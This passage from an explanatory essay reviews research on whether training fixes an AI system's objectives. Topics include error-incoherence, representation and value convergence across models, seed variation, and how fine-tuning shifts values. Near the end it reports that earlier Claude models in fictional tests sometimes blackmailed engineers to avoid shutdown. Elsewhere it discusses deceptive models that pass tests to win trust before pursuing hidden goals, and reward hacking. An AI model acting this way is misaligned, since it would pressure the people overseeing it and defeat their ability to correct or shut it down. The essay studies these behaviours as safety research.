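| Weaker | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
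| Stronger | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The stronger model has an eighth of the weaker one's error, and its attempts vary less. Its error-incoherence is much higher because its bias is lower by a larger factor than its variance. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it is high when most failures occur on tests the model usually passes, and low when most occur on tests it almost never passes.

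For multiple-choice questions, the main measure uses log probabilities instead of squared distances, but bias still means a consistent lean towards a wrong answer and variance still means scatter. Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. They kept the model the same and varied only the random sampling of its answers and, for some tasks, the solved examples in the prompt, whereas statisticians traditionally estimate variance by retraining a model with different seeds or data.

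### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test and general-knowledge questions from MMLU, fixed real software, and responded to questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being shut down.

Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning and on coding tasks that took more actions. Difficulty might explain this, since harder questions usually take longer. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question by whether they used more or less reasoning than usual for that question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent. The same was true of coding attempts with more actions than usual.

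This doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic. A model may write more because it is already uncertain between two answers, and some answers to a question may be reachable only by a long argument.

By contrast, deliberately giving models larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives models more chances to notice and correct mistakes. Reasoning also raised most models' scores on the value ladders.

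Averaging over attempts worked better. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the probabilities from several attempts reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. If bias and variance started out equal, averaging four attempts would lower error-incoherence from 50% to 20%, and averaging 32 would lower it to 3%. An agent can't average over attempts at an irreversible action, such as deleting a file. Where averaging is possible, the consistent errors remain, and these are the kind that an unintended goal would produce.

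The researchers divided the MMLU questions into five groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions. Among the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

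The safety questions come closest to testing preferences. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers picked it because its variance was among the highest. When models answered such questions in their own words, their answers generally varied more when they reasoned for longer. The researchers measured this variation by converting each answer into a list of numbers, which shows how much the text differs but not whether the answers contradict one another.

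### Training a network to act as an optimiser

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a function. The function was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is a point with four coordinates, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A sets how sharply the function curves in each direction. Its graph is a four-dimensional version of a bowl, 50 times as sharply curved in one direction as in another.

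The optimiser repeatedly took a fixed-length step in the steepest downhill direction. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, from random starting points around the minimum. They wrote every position and step as a string of digits, then trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position.

In the test, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Each step began where the network's own last step had ended, so small mistakes could accumulate. In this experiment, bias is the distance between the average endpoint and the true minimum, and variance is the scatter of the endpoints around their average. Both measures give more weight to directions in which the function curves sharply.

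Error-incoherence rose as the paths got longer. The smaller networks eventually lost the correct path and stalled, which limited their variance. Larger networks made better predictions and ended with less error, but bias fell much faster than variance as networks grew, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

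The measurements support that conclusion less firmly than it seems. The networks always chose the digit to which they assigned the highest probability, so the same starting point always led to the same endpoint. The variance therefore comes from differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts. Low bias also doesn't require a network to move toward the minimum. If the starting points were spread evenly around the minimum, a network that never moved would have no bias, because its endpoints would average out to the minimum. The largest networks did follow the optimiser's path almost perfectly in the example shown, so they had learned where to go. But a faster fall in bias doesn't establish that they learned the objective first.

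### Whether this counts against the underdetermination thesis

If the researchers' reading is right, the experiment seems to contradict the underdetermination thesis. Soares expects training to make systems competent without determining their objective. A competent system with the wrong objective should usually fail in the same way each time, because it can pursue that objective effectively and rarely has a reason to vary its behaviour. Its errors would be mostly bias, but the larger networks' errors were mostly variance.

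However, this experiment fixed the objective. All the training paths led towards the same minimum, and the test used the same function as training. A real test of the thesis would need two possible objectives that match during training and differ afterwards. The science and coding tasks have a similar limitation, because accuracy and approval never conflict in them.

Hägele and colleagues make a similar point about rewards that favour the wrong objective. They divide bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and the one its developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. They worry that it will come to dominate the error if developers train a model on a badly specified objective, because greater capability shrinks the variance and the first gap but not the second. They therefore recommend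 more research on misspecified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success.

That warning concerns training that points to the wrong objective, whereas the thesis concerns training that leaves several objectives open. Error-incoherence can miss the second problem entirely. Of the ten imaginary models from earlier, five aim to be accurate and five aim to please the rater. When the accurate answer is unwelcome, each model makes the same choice at every attempt, so the error of the five that please the rater is all bias. Their error-incoherence is zero, even though training produced the two objectives equally often. If researchers pooled the choices of all ten models, half of the error would be variance. They could therefore use error-incoherence to measure how far training fixes an objective, but only if they calculated it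 across training runs.

### Criticism of the measure

Soon after publication, RobertM objected in the post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the study defined incoherence narrowly but drew conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. By the study's definition, a broken program that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, and a nearly perfect model whose few errors are all random is highly incoherent, even though it might be very good at pursuing a goal that people oppose. RobertM also argued that the smaller networks in the optimiser experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, so their bias isn't evidence about a tendency to pursue the wrong goal.

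Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken program and apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, but defended the measure. He argued that a high share of variance is reassuring because it means a model pursuing an unintended goal would not do so consistently across copies or over time. A deceptive model, by contrast, would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, which counts as bias.

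This is right when the deception shows. But a model that answers every test question correctly to gain people's trust makes no errors to divide into bias and variance. If such a model also made a few random mistakes, it would have high error-incoherence until it acted on its real goal.

The two sides also disagreed about the effect of size. RobertM observed that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that error-incoherence clearly rose in two of the three comparisons involving intelligence or size. But those two were the survey and the optimiser experiment, and the results for actual language models were mixed. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

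### Measuring the same answers in other ways

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more technical problem with error-incoherence, which can differ widely between equally consistent models. For multiple-choice answers given as single letters, it is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to that question, divided by the number of wrong answers. A model that gets every question right eight times out of nine scores 1.000, because all its wrong answers differ from its most common one. An equally consistent model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right answer once scores 0.125.

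The effect on comparisons between sizes is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 40 | 10 |
| Other questions, and how often the model is right | 60, at 8 in 10 | 90, at 9 in 10 |
| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | 520 | 190 |
| Answers that differ from the most common one | 120 | 90 |
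| Error-incoherence | 23% | 47% |

The larger model changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is twice as high because it makes far fewer consistent mistakes. Squared distances have the same problem, since error-incoherence for a single unit test rises in proportion to the pass rate.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original study's data, including how often two answers to the same question differ and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The result was the same on GPQA.

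Larger models therefore give less erratic answers, even on hard questions. Error-incoherence measures the kind of error a model makes when it fails, so it can rise even as the model's answers become less erratic. The finding about longer reasoning is harder to attribute to accuracy alone. Models were less accurate on questions that took more reasoning. If accuracy alone determined error-incoherence, their errors on those questions should have been more consistent, but they were more scattered.

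### Erratic errors and incoherent preferences

Error-incoherence is a poor measure of whether a model's preferences are coherent. A model with cyclic preferences has no variance if it makes the same choices every time, and its bias is undefined because there are no correct answers to compare its choices with. Variation can also come from pursuing a single goal well, as when a good rock-paper-scissors player changes moves to stay unpredictable.

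Random answers can create preference cycles as well as scattered errors. *Utility Engineering* reports that cycle rates fall as models become more capable, which fits Graham and colleagues' finding that larger models change their answers less often. Hägele and colleagues' results do not contradict either trend, because they concern a share of the remaining error.

Graham and colleagues also warn that varied answers need not mean incoherence. A question may be ambiguous, or a model may have no preference between the options. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to a forced choice between lives in different countries, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

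To reduce both problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers. One was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another was what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words, and another language model grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question. This result doesn't prove that the models are coherent, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, and developers may have trained the models to answer many of them consistently.

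Models fine-tuned on narrow material were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code held the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question, and gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. That training also lowered its mathematics test score by 16 percentage points, so general damage may explain part of its incoherence, though other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without losing any mathematical ability. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI and count their harmful answers, but that count can't distinguish a model with a stable harmful goal from one that describes a different goal each time someone asks.

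## Whether separately trained models reach the same facts and the same values

Comparing separately trained models tests determinacy more directly than checking one model for contradictions. If the underdetermination thesis is right, separately trained models should agree more closely about the world than about which outcomes are better. Researchers have found some agreement on both, but most compared models that differ in data, size and developer all at once.

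### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Pictures and sentences are like two sets of shadows of the same world, so a network that models either well enough should represent that world.

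Two networks may store the same information in different places, so researchers can't compare their activations number by number. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They gave images from Wikipedia to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each of 1,024 image-caption pairs, they found the ten other images closest to the image in the vision model's activations, and the ten other captions closest to the caption in the language model's activations. The score is the average share of those ten images whose own captions are among the ten captions.

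Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models. But the highest similarity score was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours matched. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The paper also proves a version of convergence for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. In that world, certain learners end up with vectors whose similarity reflects how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict.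 Karkada and colleagues used the same quantity to explain maps of months and places. Real pictures and descriptions don't match up so neatly. For example, no obvious picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech.

### How much of the convergence survives criticism

Some similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons. Wider networks score higher by chance when the number of inputs is small. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

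To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that captions no longer matched images and measured how high the scores still were. A measure that compares all the similarities among inputs had a correlation of 0.86 with language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

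Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million examples instead of 1,024, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a picture of a car with the few other cars available. In a large one, the vision model can find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make, so their lists no longer overlap. The rise in scores with language ability also levelled off among recent models. However, the larger collection did not lower scores for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, which are the more relevant comparison for two language models.

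Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies conflict partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. A test that always uses ten neighbours gets stricter as the collection grows, because the tenth neighbour is then much closer. They also found that the correction for chance can remove a trend that may be real. In one family of language models, the correlation between model size and the best match over all layers was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after the correction. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge on an overall layout.

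Shared neighbours would mean little if each network used the information differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested whether networks use it similarly by finding, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation fitted on some words approximately matched one model's directions to another's, including for words left out of the fit. Adding a rotated direction to the text input of an image generator changed the object in the picture. Compared with a similarity score, these results are better evidence that models share something they use.

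Even complete similarity between two models wouldn't show that they are right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the hypothesis lacks a strong enough criterion for what a representation is about. Two networks trained on the same faulty atlas could match perfectly because both misplace a village in the same way.

### Utility convergence

Mazeika and colleagues made a similar comparison for values by measuring how closely each pair of models matched in their fitted utilities for the 500 outcomes. Models with higher MMLU scores had more similar utilities. In a second analysis, they grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and found that the spread of utilities within these groups of five shrank as scores rose. They call this utility convergence.

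Less noise in the models' answers could produce part of this convergence. Suppose two models have identical underlying utilities, but random error accounts for 40% of the variation in each measured list. The correlation between the lists will be about 0.6. If error falls to 10%, the correlation rises to 0.9 with no change in the underlying utilities. To separate convergence from better measurement, researchers would need to estimate each model's utilities twice and correct for the disagreement between the two estimates.

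Models' answers to Moral Machine dilemmas can also be compared with people's. Takemoto found that the distance between a model's answers and the average human pattern fell by 21% with each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance, and the trend held after Takemoto controlled for model family. Release date explained no further variation once size was taken into account, though 95% of the models came from 2024 and 2025. Models that reasoned before answering were also closer to people, and this effect was larger for small models.

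Two models that are both close to the human average can't be very far from each other, so this is also evidence that models converge. But Takemoto preferred chat versions of each model because base models often gave unreliable answers, so the trend could come from pre-training on text or from later training.

### Shared text, similar feedback or discovery

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' values converge because their pre-training data overlaps. There is some evidence that pre-training has a lasting effect on values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models, including Llama and Gemma, while controlling for the source and amount of preference data. The reward models still favoured different values, and the differences matched those between the base models. Overlapping data could therefore make models' values more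 alike, though it evidently had not given these base models the same values.

Pre-training text doesn't fix a model's final values, however. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. Each copy learned from a different mixture of the two parties' answers. On questions where a copy sided with one party's majority, the share of answers that sided with Democrats ranged from 0% for one copy to 99% for another. Because all eleven started from the same base model, the difference came entirely from this later training.

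Similar later training is therefore a plausible second cause. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced most of a model's values to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Training on widely used preference data changed those values little, because the preferred and rejected answers in that data expressed similar values. Training on preference data that the researchers built with a wider gap in values could override what the model had learned from the examples. If developers use similar example answers, their models could end up with similar values even if their raters disagree.

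Models may also learn values from one another. Liu and colleagues had their partisan models answer ordinary tasks, then trained smaller models, some from other families, on the answers. The smaller models acquired the partisan preferences even though the training text contained no explicit opinion questions.

A third possibility is that capable models discover values that all good reasoners would come to hold. The strongest evidence for this would be agreement among models that had learned from very different texts and feedback. The agreement found so far looks more like the result of a common background. In *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), models facing moral dilemmas most often chose options based on care and fairness and rarely chose those based on loyalty or sanctity. That profile roughly matches the prevailing morality of rich Western countries, where much of the models' training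 material comes from. The models' preferences also changed with how the researchers posed the dilemma, so models can share a profile without having stable preferences.

Agreement between models can also grow without bringing them closer to people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that 18 models picked out of web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. The median agreement was 0.093 between two models and 0.040 between two readers. Agreement between models rose from 0.056 for pairs from 2024 to 0.178 for pairs from 2026. But no model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. If models had discovered what readers generally find important, they should have agreed with readers more than other readers did, because a typical reader's choices also reflect personal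 interests. Highlighting is a judgement of importance, though, and the result may not hold for moral judgements.

Shared text and similar later training both have experimental support, but discovery has little. In a strong version of discovery, a model would resist values that conflict with what it has found. Liu and colleagues' results count against this version, but their models were small, and a defender could reply that only far more capable systems would resist.

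The convergence is also incomplete. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, then compared which families of value words appeared in 54 final versions. The average overlap was 0.587 between versions by the same model and 0.476 between versions by different models. Different models shared much of their value vocabulary, but each also had some of its own.

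### Why agreement does not show that one objective fits

When training rewards two objectives equally, separately trained models can still learn the same one if it is easier for networks to learn. The tendency towards simple solutions that Huh and colleagues describe could produce this agreement.

Models can agree because they share training data or because their data describe the same world. Two models trained on entirely different books about France should still put Paris in the same place, because both sets of books describe the same country. If the books came from two societies with different values, there may be nothing comparable to make the models' values agree. When models have overlapping training data, their agreement alone can't show whether it comes from the shared data or the shared world.

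Older experiments show how models can do equally well in training and then behave differently. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards reaching a coin, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in every training level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that many training strategies carry this risk when the environment doesn't distinguish between two goals.

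An agent that runs right shows that training can select an unintended objective, but not that the objective varies between training runs. D'Amour and colleagues studied such variation under the name "underspecification". They showed that networks differing only in random seed could have nearly the same overall accuracy but disagree on individual predictions and differ in measured biases. Those experiments mostly concerned prediction, so underspecification can affect what a model knows as well as its goals.

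### Retraining language models with new seeds

Researchers rarely train a large model more than once because it is so expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained 45 new models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters, using nine new random seeds at each of five sizes. Apart from a few outlying runs, the models learned similarly across seeds.

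*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token predictions differed between models trained with different seeds. Early in training, the predictions quickly became more alike, then sharply diverged. They slowly converged again in larger models, but never did in smaller ones. This supports the view that what a model learns depends less on the seed as models get larger. But predictions converged less reliably for rare words and for content words, which include the names of people and places. Seeds therefore seem to matter more for obscure facts than for grammar.

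For behaviour closer to values, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared which requests models refused. The correlation between models' refusals was 0.984 when only the seed for later training differed, 0.811 when the pre-training seed differed, and 0.779 when the pre-training data differed too. In this experiment, chance differences in pre-training mattered far more than the choice of data. Refusals are only indirect evidence of values, though, because two models with the same aims could differ in how well they recognise a harmful request.

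The random seed for later training also had little effect on the partisan preferences that Liu and colleagues studied. When they repeated the later training with three seeds, the spread in agreement scores was between 0.012 and 0.076, whereas changing the mixture of opinions could move the score across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. All three runs started from the same pre-trained network, so they don't show whether a separately pre-trained network would respond the same way.

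*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) comes closest to a joint comparison of knowledge and dispositions. It repeated fine-tuning with three seeds and found that scores for cognitive biases varied slightly more than MMLU scores. However, cognitive biases are patterns of faulty reasoning rather than values, and three seeds give only a rough estimate of variation. No published study appears to have repeated pre-training and then compared the resulting models on both facts and values, so the thesis's central prediction about seeds remains untested. A good test would give each model forced choices about facts and about outcomes, as Chawla, Thompson and Young did, and correct both sets of answers for noise.

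### How readily training moves values

Mazeika and colleagues changed the utilities of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model by fine-tuning it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. A language model played the assembly's members, with profiles drawn from US census data, and chose between outcomes on their behalf. After fine-tuning, the Llama model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly fell. The share of its open-ended answers that matched its highest-ranked option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, so the connection between its ranking and its free-form answers weakened somewhat but mostly remained.

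Training can move values further than its data would suggest. On questions that the training had covered in different wording, Liu and colleagues' models usually became more one-sided than the mixture they had learned from when they answered without reasoning. On questions the training hadn't covered, their preferences shifted in the same direction but by less.

Whether such a shift can be undone depends on the training method. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought all eleven Llama models back to an even split. Direct preference optimisation on a balanced mixture, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, left the models close to their earlier preferences. Two models whose last round of training used the same data can therefore still have different values because of what they learned before.

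A model's training history can affect how easily its answers change, even when its current answers don't reveal that history. Liu and colleagues tested how often an intervention in the prompt changed the answers of models that favoured Republican answers at the end of training. It did so 2% of the time for models that had also favoured Republican answers after the first stage, and 10% of the time for models that had started out neutral.

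These results show that developers can change values easily, but they don't show that values are easier to change than facts. A developer could also fine-tune a model to name the wrong capital of France. A fair comparison would apply the same amount of training to a value and a fact, then check how far each change spread to related questions.

The main practical difficulty is getting a change in a model's behaviour to spread beyond the cases used in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop misbehaviour in tests built on fictional ethical dilemmas, where earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models on similar cases improved their scores on these tests, but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, and reduced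 its own misbehaviour on the tests almost to zero. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training on reasons and examples from other settings may therefore shape a model's values more broadly than training on the desired behaviour alone.

Jack Lindsey was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that Anthropic's alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on facts can also generalise poorly. For example, Park's network could use the invented cities only in questions about distance.
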